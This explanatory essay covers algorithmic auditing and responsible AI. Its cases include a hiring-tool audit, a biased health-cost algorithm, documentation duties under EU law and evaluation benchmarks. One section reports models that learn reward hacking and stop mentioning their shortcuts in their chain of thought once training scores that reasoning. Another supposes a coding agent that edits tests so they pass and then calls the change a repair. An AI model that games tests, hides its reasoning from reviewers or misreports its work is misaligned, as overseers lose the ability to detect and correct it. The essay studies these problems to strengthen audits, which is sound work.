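# Design, coding, evaluation and auditing in responsible AI: what an effective algorithmic audit requires

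## The stages of responsible AI and the place of the audit

Responsible AI is the effort to build and run AI systems in ways that limit the harm they do and leave somebody answerable for it. People often divide this work into four stages: design, coding, evaluation and auditing. An algorithmic audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations, and is meant to hold someone to account. The organisation being examined is called the auditee. Auditors have examined hiring software, face recognition, search engines and child-welfare systems, and more recently the large language models behind chatbots.

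### One hiring tool through four stages

The startup pymetrics sells employers a service that screens job applicants. Applicants play twelve short computer games derived from psychological studies, and software predicts from their play which of them resemble the employer's best staff. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the service. Computer scientists at Northeastern University did the audit and wrote the paper with pymetrics employees, who contributed background but did not write or alter the audit's methods and results.

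In the design stage, a pymetrics analyst asks the employer what the job involves and how the employer judges performance. Staff already in the job then play the games. The decisions made in this stage about what counts as a good employee and a fair result govern everything after it.

Coding turns those decisions into a model, a mathematical function that combines an input with adjustable numbers to produce an output. In the pymetrics software, the input is 64 measurements of how a person played, and the output is a score. Training sets the adjustable numbers using examples. The pymetrics software compares the games of 50 to 100 strong performers at the client company with those of a sample of other players, to look for settings that tell the two groups apart. A large language model takes in text and produces text, using billions of adjustable numbers that engineers call weights. The trained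 model then goes to the next stage, along with the program and data that produced it.

Evaluation measures what the system does. The developer usually carries it out, and has no duty to judge the result or act on it. At pymetrics, a data scientist runs the new model on a third set of players, typically more than 10,000, who have stated their gender and ethnicity and whose games were not used to train it. Three measures help to show whether the model favours some groups. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group.

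Suppose a tool selects 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. The gap is 10 percentage points, and the impact ratio for women is 20 / 30 = 0.67. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US guidelines on employee selection, the ratio should not fall below 0.8, so this tool fails.

Two pairs of selection rates can have the same gap but different ratios. Rates of 30% and 20% are 10 points apart and fail with a ratio of 0.67, while rates of 90% and 80% are also 10 points apart but pass with a ratio of 0.89. Rates of 3% and 2% are only one point apart, yet they fail at 0.67. The ratio also depends on whether selections or rejections are counted. In the first example, the rejection rates are 70% and 80%, which give a ratio of 0.875. Because the result can also change with the cut-off, pymetrics tests each model at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, where it usually divides applicants into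 tiers. If no model is both accurate and fair enough, the analyst may go back to the employer and redefine what counts as a good employee. Evaluation therefore ends with either a model that has passed these tests or a problem for the designers to solve.

In the summer of 2020, the Northeastern team audited the company's claim that every model it releases meets the four-fifths rule. They checked the source code, the data from one completed client project and the staff's pre-release review. The code calculated the ratio correctly, and training did not use gender or ethnicity. When the team fed in doctored employee data, they could not get a biased model past the tests. At this stage, people who had not built the system gave a public verdict on the company's claim.

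How much auditors can establish depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, find this distinction too coarse and define seven levels of access, from indirect observation of the development process up to full disclosure of the model. The Northeastern team had the source code and training data, which put it near the top of that scale.

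### No standard list of stages

Other writers divide the same work into different stages, and the field has no agreed template. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) attributes this partly to how AI teams work. US law requires medical device makers to document each stage of development, from design input to verification. AI teams, by contrast, mostly work in fast, repeated cycles, often without writing requirements down, and their steps vary with the product and the industry.

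Three published schemes show these differences. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) took seven phases from the AI auditing framework of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) used five stages in a procedure for checking systems against the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, then still a draft. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) borrowed five steps from information security, where practitioners assume that some attacks will succeed and prepare their response in advance.

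| Scheme | Before building | Building | Testing | In use and after | Place of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages | Design | Coding | Evaluation | No stage | Final stage |
| Morley and colleagues | Business and use-case development; design | Training and test data procurement; building | Testing | Deployment; monitoring | No separate phase |
| *capAI* | Design | Development | Evaluation | Operation; retirement | A review across all five stages |
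| Galinkin | Planning and review; design review | Harm modelling | Penetration testing | Incident response, then planning and review again | No separate step |

The four-stage scheme is the only one that includes the audit as a stage, but it is also the only one that leaves out the system's use after deployment. The regulator's phases come from an auditing framework but do not include an audit, presumably because they list what an auditor should examine. They also include a separate phase for data. In the pymetrics case, the data work is split between design (choosing whose staff play the games) and coding (choosing which other players form the comparison group), so anyone checking the four stages one by one could easily miss it.

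The *capAI* review follows a system from first design to retirement. It produces a confidential internal protocol, a datasheet for the EU's public database of high-risk systems and an optional scorecard for customers. Floridi and his co-authors call the protocol and scorecard together a comprehensive audit, although an organisation can carry out the whole review itself.

Galinkin's scheme is a loop. While engineers train the model, colleagues from across the organisation ask what could go wrong and for whom (harm modelling). A friendly team then attacks the finished system to find ways it could hurt people (penetration testing). Problems that arise in use inform the next round of planning, which may end in a decision not to use AI. Galinkin acknowledges that the scheme assumes organisations want to find and repair the harms they cause. Outsiders cannot take this for granted, which is largely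 why independent audits exist.

### Where the tools are, and how few have proof behind them

Developers who want to follow any of these schemes can choose from many checklists, code libraries and documentation templates. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 of these tools and sorted them by nine stages and six roles. They found evidence for only 82 of them (36.3%) that the makers had checked whether the tool was usable or did what it promised, and they counted even a hypothetical case study as evidence.

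The 82 tools with some validation cluster in the technical middle of a project. Many serve several stages at once, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Stage | Share of validated tools | Role | Share of validated tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical modelling | 59.8% | Developers | 78.0% |
| Data processing | 53.7% | Designers | 53.7% |
| Problem formulation | 32.9% | Organisational leaders | 18.3% |
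| Monitoring | 26.8% | End-users | 11.0% |
| Deployment | 23.2% | Affected communities | 9.8% |
| Value proposition (is AI worth using here at all?) | 17.1% | | |

Only two validated tools covered every stage, a framework from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found a similar shortage at both ends of the process, with two tools for problem formulation, two for design and three for monitoring. The larger review, by Kuehnert and colleagues, excluded tools meant for governments and policy-makers and classed auditors as "deployers", so its figures describe the tools an organisation can use on itself and are much less informative about those available to outside auditors.

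An auditor at a typical company will probably find decent records of how engineers processed the data and fitted the model, but thin records of why the company wanted the system. Interviews with developers in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021) support this. Teams either omitted responsible-AI requirements or wrote them as high-level objectives that no one could verify against the system's outputs. In such cases, the auditor must find or write criteria before assessing the system.

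### What separates an audit from an evaluation

People now use the word "audit" for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including ordinary accuracy tests, as Vecchione, Barocas and Levy observed in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021). *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit more narrowly, as an independent assessment of an identified target that evaluates articulated expectations, with accountability as its declared or implicit objective.

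Each term in the definition limits what counts as an audit. Independence excludes engineers checking their own work, though a separate team inside the same company qualifies. The need for an identified target excludes studies of toy models that researchers train for the purpose, though a widely used open-source model can stand in for a closed commercial product. An audit also needs expectations, which may be as loose as a list of principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule. Accountability means that the result should inform a judgement with consequences, so a paper that measures fairness in the abstract is not an audit, even if its statistics are good.

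An evaluation is one component of an audit. In an evaluation, the earlier impact ratio of 0.67 is a figure in a data scientist's notebook, and nobody has to act on it. In an audit, someone outside the engineering team compares the same figure with 0.8, concludes that the tool fails, and reports this to people who can demand a change. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) adopt the same definition in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* and stress that an audit does not stop at performance analysis, because the auditee must then answer for the findings or act on them. They also warn of audit washing, the use of a weak audit to make an inadequate system look approved, and cite research on audits under New York City's hiring-tool law as an example.

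An older definition comes from software engineering. A standard from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, quoted by Raji and colleagues, defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software products and processes conform to the applicable regulations, standards, plans and specifications. The definition's strength is that it covers how people work as well as what they make. But it limits the auditor to checking against existing documents, and it doesn't mention accountability for the result. Software that follows a bad specification would pass, provided it broke no regulation or standard. Raji and her co-authors illustrate this with a power plant that generates electricity reliably but pollutes the whole time.

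*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes verification from evaluation for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the best available capability. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, while evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation. A frontier audit, as the paper defines it, does both, with deep access to information the company does not publish. By these definitions, the pymetrics audit was mostly verification. The team confirmed what the company said about its models and left open whether the four-fifths rule was the right standard to promise.

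### Accountants and housing testers

Algorithmic auditing grew out of two quite different traditions, one of which is financial auditing. Companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, but for some years their auditors kept to manual procedures and worked "around the computer". According to Raji and colleagues, this changed after the Equity Funding Corporation scandal and the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, both in the 1970s. Companies built internal controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the requirements for financial reporting and fraud detection. An auditor with only black-box access to an AI model is in a similar position to the auditors of the 1950s.

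The other line runs through the American civil rights movement. In the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination that the law did not yet forbid, hoping at least to shame or persuade the people responsible. By the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development was sponsoring tests across the country. Testers matched in every respect the researchers could control except race went to look for a home, and the researchers compared how agents and landlords treated them. The results influenced federal policy. Later researchers mostly sent employers fictitious CVs instead, varying the name or another signal of race or gender, and counted the replies. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) notes that US courts have accepted such studies as legal despite the deception they involve.

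The outside auditor, the unannounced test and the concern with discrimination all come from this second line, and so does a known weakness. Vecchione and colleagues point out that CV studies cover only a small part of hiring. An analysis of more than 100 such studies of racial discrimination in employment found that only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and that substantial further discrimination took place after the invitation to interview. The same limit applies to pymetrics. Even if a recommendation list has an impact ratio above 0.8, the employer who receives it then reads CVs and holds interviews, and can undo the balance at either step.

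### Last stage, or every stage?

An audit at the end of the process may come too late to change anything important. In *Foundations for fairness in digital health apps*, Buda, Guerreiro and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to algorithmic audits in general, and say it is strongest when the fault lies in a choice made early in a product's development. Their example is an audit that some of them had previously carried out. Under the principle of data minimisation, a company collects only the data its service needs, so it often has no record of users' gender, age or ethnicity. Such a decision, made at the design stage to protect privacy, limits what any later audit can find. Without those records, nobody can compute a selection rate by group, and the auditors had to rely on indirect evidence of bias.

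Raji and colleagues conclude that auditors should be present during development. SMACTR, their procedure for internal audits, runs alongside the engineering work and can lead the company to abandon a product before launch, whereas an outside audit of a live system usually begins after the system has harmed people. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) likewise treats each phase of development as something to audit separately. A further reason comes from the developers in the interview study, who usually assessed risk at one step, "done-once-and-forget", which hardly suits systems that keep learning.

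Early audits can also miss problems because they examine a system before anyone uses it. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition product, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had left the confidence threshold at the default of 80% instead of setting it at 99%, as it recommended for public-safety uses. An auditor who had read only the manual would have found that recommendation sensible. Vecchione and colleagues take the episode as a reason to test systems under the conditions in which people use them. Working closely with engineers also has a drawback. Under SMACTR, auditors sometimes write a product's missing documentation themselves, which must make it harder for them to condemn the product.

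The two positions are compatible, because neither requires a single audit at a fixed point. Birhane and colleagues include audits done before deployment, during a restricted release and after wide adoption. Brundage and colleagues go further for frontier models, where a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They propose periodic deep reviews of areas that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between. On that view, the audit is better described as a job that someone independent of the builders does at several points than as a fourth stage.

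Starting the audit earlier would not have been enough in the pymetrics case, though. The Northeastern team agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of demographic categories, and not to test combined groups such as Black men or Asian women. They also did not assess whether the games measure anything that matters for the job, which they considered beyond their competence as computer scientists. These were all design decisions, and the same terms would have kept the team from examining them even on the first day of the project.

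## Design and coding: choices an auditor must be able to trace

The Northeastern team left pymetrics' design decisions out of its audit. Auditors who do examine such decisions need written records of them, because they cannot tell from a finished model's weights which goals the designers considered and rejected, or which people a programmer dropped from the data.

Much of the design stage consists of choosing what to predict. An organisation starts with an aim, such as hiring good employees or helping the sickest patients, but its data do not directly record who is a good employee or who is sickest. Its designers therefore pick something the data do contain and have the model predict that. Data scientists call this work problem formulation. The quantity the model predicts is the target, and it is usually a proxy for what the organisation wants to know. For example, pymetrics treated a good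 employee as someone who plays the games the way the client's strong performers do.

Ordinary accuracy tests cannot show that a stand-in is poor, because they compare the model's predictions with the stand-in itself.

### Health cost in place of health need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and more attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose the patients. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that one widely used tool ranked White patients above Black patients who were sicker.

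At the large academic hospital the researchers studied, the software ranked patients by risk. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. They also had the software's inputs, target and scores, which outsiders rarely get, so they could compare each score with the patient's later costs and health.

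Their main test was calibration. A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Here R is the score, Y is the outcome and E means the average. The answer depends on what Y is. The software's target was a patient's total medical cost in the coming year, which it predicted from the previous year's insurance claims. When Y is cost, the two sides are nearly equal. When Y is health, they are not:

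| Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers calculated that the gap in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

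Medical costs and illness diverge because equally sick people do not all receive the same care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that poorer patients face, such as transport, work and child care, and to research on mistrust and on how doctors perceive Black patients. Leaving race out of the software's inputs made no difference to this problem, because the costs it was built to predict already reflected the disparity.

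To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated a selection without the health gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at that cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their targets: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. In the highest-risk group, 14.1% of patients were Black under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. Changing the target reduced performance only slightly. The patients whom the total-cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1%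 for the chronic-conditions model, and the models did about equally well on the other outcomes.

Cost was a defensible choice because insurers record it carefully and the programme exists partly to save money. The rest of the industry had chosen it too. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. This outside evaluation could not have found the problem because it used the same proxy as the developers. An auditor has to compare the scores with another measure of the original aim, and therefore needs to know both the aim and the proxy the designers chose for it.

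The doctors did not make up for the poor target either. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference is well within chance. If it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%. "A doctor makes the final decision" is a common entry in design documents. This result gives auditors good reason to ask for evidence that the doctor's decision changes anything.

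### Deciding whether to build

An impact assessment is a document in which an organisation describes a proposed system, the people it may affect, the harm it may do them and the planned safeguards. Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must complete one before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The organisation must explain in the assessment why the processing is necessary and proportionate. If the safeguards would still leave a high risk, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before processing the data.

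The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also requires public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems, such as lenders that score people's credit, to assess the effects on fundamental rights. They must name the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms, the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if harm occurs. The assessment may stop a deployment, but it usually happens after somebody else has built the system, which is too late to change the target.

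*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a guide based on more than 100 publications and on advice from experts in industry and universities. Its questions for designers include whether the task needs AI at all, whether earlier attempts in the field treated people unfairly, and whether the model should assist people or replace them. Teams following it should also list the nuance they lose in turning a goal into a machine-learning task. At the hospital, that list would have had to include the fact that some sick people receive little care.

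Another of its questions is whether a model could hurt people even when it works. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a model that Stanford researchers trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They reject the idea that facial measurements can reveal orientation, and note that labelling people without their consent can lead to young people losing their homes, or to prosecution in countries where gay relationships are illegal. Better accuracy would not remove that danger, so it is sensible to stop such a project before anyone collects data.

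The playbook doesn't tell a team when to stop. Its creators start from the view that people hold different and equally valid values, so they leave that judgement to the reader. A team that wants its assessment to be able to stop a project therefore has to set the conditions for stopping before work begins and name a person with the authority to apply them. Reasonable conditions would end the project if a simpler method is enough, if the system would do serious harm even when accurate, or if no available target matches the aim closely enough. An auditor can then check the decision against these conditions. The auditor can also ask for past proposals that the organisation turned down, because if there are none, the assessments may be a formality.

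Developers have options between building an AI system and not building one. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, the interview study with developers, treats the use of AI as a major architectural decision and suggests designing AI components so that operators can turn them off or switch them from making decisions to making suggestions. One interviewee described a clinical system in which doctors could send patients for further review even if the software had not flagged them as high risk.

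People who assess harm need to understand what the engineers plan to do. For *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight practitioners and found that engineers rarely pass on technical choices in a form that designers and product managers can examine. They built a planning tool in which engineers describe each stage of development in a block, and their colleagues review the blocks using a checklist and imaginary stakeholders generated by a language model. Eighteen practitioners in six teams tried the tool and identified on average 195% more problematic design choices with it than with Google Docs and an existing harm-modelling guide. The harms they found also scored as more likely to occur. The study is small and concerns harms that people foresaw, which may differ from those that would have happened. The blocks also give an auditor a record of each technical choice in language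 that a non-engineer can question.

### Where errors enter the code

After the designers choose a target, engineers collect data and write the programs that train the model. Errors can enter at every step, and an auditor needs a different record to find each kind.

Data collection determines whom the model learns about. The hospital's data covered insured patients with a primary care doctor, and a model trained on that data might perform poorly for other patients. To notice this, an auditor needs a record of where the data came from, when it was collected, and what rules the team used to exclude people. Manual work needs a record too. One developer in the interview study described checking a large collection of images to make sure none showed a person. Without a record of who checked the images and what they removed, an auditor would have to repeat the search.

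Labelling attaches the right answer, or a person's group, to each example. Even a simple label depends on a rule. Obermeyer and colleagues counted patients as Black if they identified as Black, even if they also gave another race, but as White only if they named no other race or ethnicity. A different rule would change the groups, and perhaps the size of the disparity between them. When people label by hand, such as when rating a chatbot's answers, they misread instructions and disagree with one another. Averaging their labels hides both, so auditors should ask for the written instructions and each rater's separate answers.

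Errors in the training code can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a programmer predicting next year's costs accidentally includes some of next year's claims among the inputs. The model will seem very accurate in testing but fail in use, when those claims do not yet exist. Repeated records can cause a similar error. The hospital's data contained about 100,000 yearly records from 49,618 patients, so splitting them at random by record would put some of the same patients in both the training and test sets. To find such mistakes, an auditor must see the code that prepares the data and a list of the records used for training and for testing.

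The training objective is the formula used to score the model while it learns. It should implement the designers' target, but a wrong sign, a misplaced weighting or a penalty applied to the wrong text can make the two differ. To find such an error, the auditor has to compare the design document with the code that ran.

Version control software stores every change to a program with its author and date, so an auditor can see who altered the objective and when. But teams often keep data, settings and weights elsewhere, and can lose track of which combination produced which model. An audit of one version is then weak evidence about the version customers use. A release record solves this by linking each model to its exact code, data and settings, with a hash of every file. A hash, or digital fingerprint, is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. An auditor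 can recompute the hash of the model on the server and check that it matches the record.

Automated tests check that the code does what its authors intended. They miss problems if they cover the wrong things, or if an engineer under pressure deletes a test that keeps failing. A useful record therefore includes failed results and the history of changes to the tests. Logs are automatic records of what happened while a program ran. An auditor can learn from a training log that engineers restarted a run halfway with different settings, which would not be evident from the final code or model.

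### Training that damages the evidence

Google's work on Gemini 4 Argon, a model it announced in October 2026, shows how a training objective can make later evidence unreliable. Recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers improve these models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model learns reward hacking, which means using a shortcut that earns the score without doing the task. The shortcut often appears in the model's reasoning, so reviewers read it to catch reward hacking.

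Google analysed a run it had already carried out to see what happens when training also scores the written reasoning. According to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

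For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, about 11 were silent. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. The number of silent shortcuts therefore roughly quadrupled. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, although it had grown.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed about level in that run, which supports the explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. The comparison covers two runs, and the first was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. A decline is to be expected when the score depends on the reasoning, because such a score can reward a model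 for not mentioning its shortcuts.

A technical fault at Anthropic exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. As a result, training accidentally scored some of these production models' reasoning. Redwood Research credits Anthropic for its openness in disclosing the fault, but argues that repeated incidents of this kind show poor processes, and that the latest one considerably weakens confidence in the models' reasoning as a sign of their intentions. Google's figures do not indicate how much an exposure of 8% matters.

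This error makes later tests less reliable, whereas most coding errors make a model worse at something, which a later test may find. Correcting the code doesn't undo the effect on a trained model, because the weights keep what the model has learned. Anyone who relies on a model's reasoning as evidence needs to know whether training ever rewarded or penalised that reasoning. Engineers can test for the fault before a run starts by keeping the model's final answer fixed, changing only the reasoning, and checking that the reward stays the same. Google's analysts could measure the damage afterwards only because they had records of the model's output from early and late in the run to compare.

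Old models are worth keeping for the same reason. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what its written reasoning contains better than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew about this ability when the model was released, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

### Datasheets, model cards and the law

Two voluntary formats bring some of these records together. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in 2018, modelling it on the sheets that accompany electronic components. It describes a dataset's purpose, contents and gaps, how it was collected and labelled, and which uses suit it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed with the model card, a short document that gives a trained model's intended uses, limits and test results, with the results broken down by group where possible.

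At the hospital, a good datasheet for the insurance claims would have included a warning that costs reflect the care people receive, which may fall short of what they need. But a model card with accuracy figures for Black and White patients would have been falsely reassuring, because the software predicted costs about equally well for both. The developer writes both documents, so an auditor should check their claims against the code and data.

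The AI Act makes documentation compulsory for high-risk systems, from dates that vary with the kind of system. Under Article 11, the provider must prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market and keep it up to date. The contents, listed in Annex IV, include:

- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the system is designed to optimise for
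- the origin of the training data, how the provider selected it, and the methods of labelling and cleaning
- the test measures used, with test logs and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- changes to the system during its lifetime

The provider must keep this file for ten years. If the Act had applied to the hospital's software, the file would have listed "total medical cost" as what the system optimises for, and a careful reader could have asked whether cost reflected need.

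Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs help an investigator reconstruct a bad decision or notice that a system has started to behave differently. They don't cover training, so a misplaced penalty like Google's wouldn't appear in them.

Large language models are subject to a separate duty under Article 53, which requires providers of general-purpose models to document the training process, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for, and to give this documentation to the authorities on request. Whether an independent auditor may see it is a separate question. The documentation records what the developer intended to do. The exposure of the reasoning at Anthropic was a departure from the plan, so an honest description based on the plan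 would have omitted it. An auditor would need the code and logs from the run itself to detect it.

### When AI writes the code

AI systems now do part of the programming that these records describe. In a 2026 report, Google assesses its own practice and finds that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated, although humans remain involved and the work has not accelerated significantly from end to end. The humans' role matters to an auditor because the person who approves a change may not be able to explain it, yet version control will still show that person's name beside it.

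The AI system's own account of its work is a risky substitute. Even at the start of Google's training run, the model left some of its shortcuts out of its written reasoning. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs by itself) might likewise alter a test to make it pass and describe the result as a repair. Comparing the code before and after the change would reveal this. The risk is greater when the same agent writes both the program and its tests, since one misunderstanding can then affect both. Companies can reduce the risk by having someone else write the tests for the objective and the data preparation, and by preventing the agent from editing those tests.

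Rerunning an AI coding agent is not a reliable way to check its work, because the same instructions can produce different code the next time, so the company has to save a record of what the agent did. AI-written code could be easier to trace than human code, because software can automatically store every instruction, command and test result, whereas programmers seldom write down why they chose one approach over another. No auditor can read all of these records, so it makes sense to start with changes to the objective, the data filters and the tests, where a few lines can alter what the model learns.

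AI can also fill in design documents. The imaginary stakeholders in Wu and colleagues' tool helped teams think of harms, but they are not evidence that anyone consulted the people affected. An impact assessment should therefore mark which parts came from a model.

### Records to ask for

Auditors should look for records from the time of the decision, since a team that writes its reasons down afterwards already knows how things turned out. From design and coding, an auditor needs:

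- the original aim, the chosen target, the alternatives considered and the reasons for rejecting them
- the impact assessment, with its conditions for stopping and the name of whoever made the decision
- the sources of the data, the rules for excluding people, the labelling instructions and the raters' separate answers
- the code for data preparation and for the training objective, with its full history of changes
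- a release record that links the model in use to its exact code, data and settings
- test results, including failures, and any changes to the tests
- training logs with samples of the model's output from throughout the run, and a statement of whether the reward ever depended on its written reasoning
- for AI-written code, the model and instructions used, the session log and the name of the person who approved the change

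## Evaluation before release, and why it is not yet an audit

Design and coding records describe what a team meant to build and how they built it. Finding out what the finished system does requires running it on test cases, and developers do much of this testing before release.

### From a property to a pass mark

An evaluation starts with a property that somebody cares about, such as whether an AI model can do paid office work. The evaluators turn it into a quantity they can measure and choose test cases. They then run the system, score its output and compare the score with a threshold. Each step involves choices that can change the result.

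Three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method, show how large the effect can be. Their makers all wanted to measure paid digital work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared them for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress:

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations |
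| Origin | Real jobs that freelancers had completed | Experts wrote them and made them hard for AI models | Experts wrote them |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Scoring | People compare the output with a professional's | An AI model checks the output against a list of facts | People compare the output with a professional's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

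In February 2026, estimates of how much of this work AI could do included 4%, 30% and 74%. Much of the difference comes from the test cases. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results a rater can judge by looking or listening, so many are animation and design projects, which current models do worse at than text.

Test results also depend on how evaluators run the test. A model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. In the first Remote Labor Index tests, models had one hour and little of the relevant software for projects that took people 29 hours on average. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a newer result of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so the models alone may not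 explain the whole rise. A weak setup is most dangerous when developers are testing for a harmful ability, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

The same output can count as a success or a failure depending on the scoring rule. In a benchmark of long office projects described in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model, yet it met all the criteria on only 3% of tasks. The share of criteria met may matter to an employer who can correct a draft, but one who wants to send the work straight to a client needs to know how often the model meets them all.

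*Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (Bogen, 2025), recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range of scores before they run the test. Otherwise they can look at the score first and then find a reason why it is good enough.

### A good average and a badly served group

Suppose a hiring tool sorts 1,000 applicants into suitable and unsuitable, and the evaluators know the right answer for each:

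| Group | Applicants | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| B | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

With a threshold of 10% for the overall error rate, the tool passes, even though it is wrong about almost a quarter of group B, six times the rate for group A. Group B is a tenth of the applicants, so its errors have little effect on the average. Evaluators can find the problem by setting a threshold for each group, provided they know who belongs to which group and have enough people in each to limit the effect of chance.

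Even with full figures for every group, evaluators have to decide which figures should be equal. For example, a second tool might assess two groups of 100 applicants. The base rate, the share of applicants who are actually suitable, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants the tool recommends | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable applicants among those recommended | 40 | 16 |
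| Share of suitable applicants who get a recommendation | 80% | 80% |
| Share of recommended applicants who are suitable | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants who get a recommendation | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

Suitable applicants have the same chance of being recommended in either group, and a recommendation is equally likely to be correct in both. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be recommended as one from group B, and the impact ratio is 0.4, half the minimum under the four-fifths rule.

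The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the underlying relation in 2017:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate. TPR is the share of suitable applicants who get a recommendation, PPV is the share of recommended applicants who are suitable, and FPR is the share of unsuitable applicants who get a recommendation. For group A, the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B, it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If TPR and PPV are the same in both groups, different base rates produce different FPRs, unless the tool never recommends anyone unsuitable, in which case FPR is zero for both groups. Even a perfect tool would fail the four-fifths rule here, because it would select 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

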